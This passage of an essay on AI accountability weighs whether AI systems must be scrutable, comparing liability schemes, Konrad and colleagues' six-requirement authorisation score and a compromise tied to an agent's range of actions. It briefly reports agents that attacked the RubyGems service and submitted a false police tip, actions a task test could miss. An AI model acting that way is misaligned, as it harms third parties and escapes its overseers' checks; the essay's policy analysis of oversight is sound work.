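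The case for requiring a minimum of scrutability is that accountability depends on whether people can find out what happened. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of smaller agents. Nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions, which makes it difficult to assign legal liability. A person harmed by the agent may then have no remedy, and better average performance doesn't compensate that person, since the benefits go to others. Scrutability also helps people check whether the system performs as well as its owner claims, so a company that gives it up may overestimate what it gained.

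Some kinds of accountability need less scrutability than this suggests. Weinstock and his colleagues propose classifying AI systems by their risk and by whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them, much as medieval English law classified dogs and wild animals. A city that runs a chatbot would be responsible for its bad advice, even though nobody at City Hall wrote it. Similarly, a court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without knowing why the dog bit. But an applicant who wants to challenge a refused loan needs the reasons for the decision, and an engineer needs to know what caused a failure in order to prevent another.

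Konrad and colleagues offer the most developed reply to the demand for scrutability. They accept that evidence about a model's internal workings is useful but argue that it shouldn't decide whether people may use a system. Hospitals let surgeons operate without understanding how the surgeons' brains work, relying on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Understanding a system's internals also may not make it safer. In a clinical study they cite, there was a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting hazards in a model's internal states and correcting its output.

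Konrad and colleagues also argue that AI's abilities are too uneven for general permission or a general ban, so they would authorise particular uses rather than whole models. In an experiment with consultants, AI improved work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer. Banning every system whose workings nobody can explain would also prevent uses where such a system does better than the alternatives. In the invoice example with H at $500, insisting on the bounded service instead of the integrated agent would cost $3 per invoice. In medicine, a similar rule could lead to deaths if the less transparent system detected more disease.

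Competition makes a strict requirement harder to maintain, as it does for readable reasoning. If one country imposes the requirement alone, the work may move abroad, which could reduce the share of AI use that anyone scrutinises. This is a good reason to apply the requirement to all competitors, but a weaker reason to abandon it, because the same argument would apply to many safety rules that raise costs.

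Konrad and colleagues don't treat everything as tradeable, however. They propose six requirements for high-stakes uses: a defined area of use, checks on the output, monitoring after release, a responsible person or organisation, a way to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each requirement i receives a score v_i of one if the evidence for it is sufficient and zero otherwise. The overall score is

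VC = min(v_1, …, v_6)

A score of zero on any requirement therefore blocks authorisation, however good the other evidence is. Both sides want minimum standards that good performance can't offset. They disagree mainly about whether those standards should include access to the system's reasoning or internal workings.

The reply from Konrad and colleagues is most convincing for narrow uses with independent checks. A payment tool can verify the supplier, the amount and the order whether or not anyone understands why the model requested the payment. The reply is less convincing for agents that can take many different actions, because nobody can write a check for each one. O'Keefe and Winter mention agents that attacked the software service RubyGems and others that submitted a false tip to a real police department. A test of whether the agents had completed their assigned tasks could easily have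 missed these actions.

The comparison with surgeons also has limits. A surgeon can be questioned after an operation and personally fears losing a licence, whereas with an agent only the owner has such a fear. The institutions that would replace scrutability are also often incomplete. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included plans for a forward-looking study after release. If regulators relax the demand for scrutability before such monitoring exists, they may end up with neither scrutability nor monitoring, especially as models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

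A reasonable compromise would make the requirement depend on the range of actions an agent can take. Narrow agents would need independent checks, complete records, a responsible owner and a way to appeal. An agent with broad access would also need reasoning that people can examine, or equally good evidence of why it acts as it does. The invoice agent could meet the standard for narrow agents with a strict payment tool and a named manager, though the company might also have to give unpaid suppliers a way to reach someone who can see what the agent did and overrule it.
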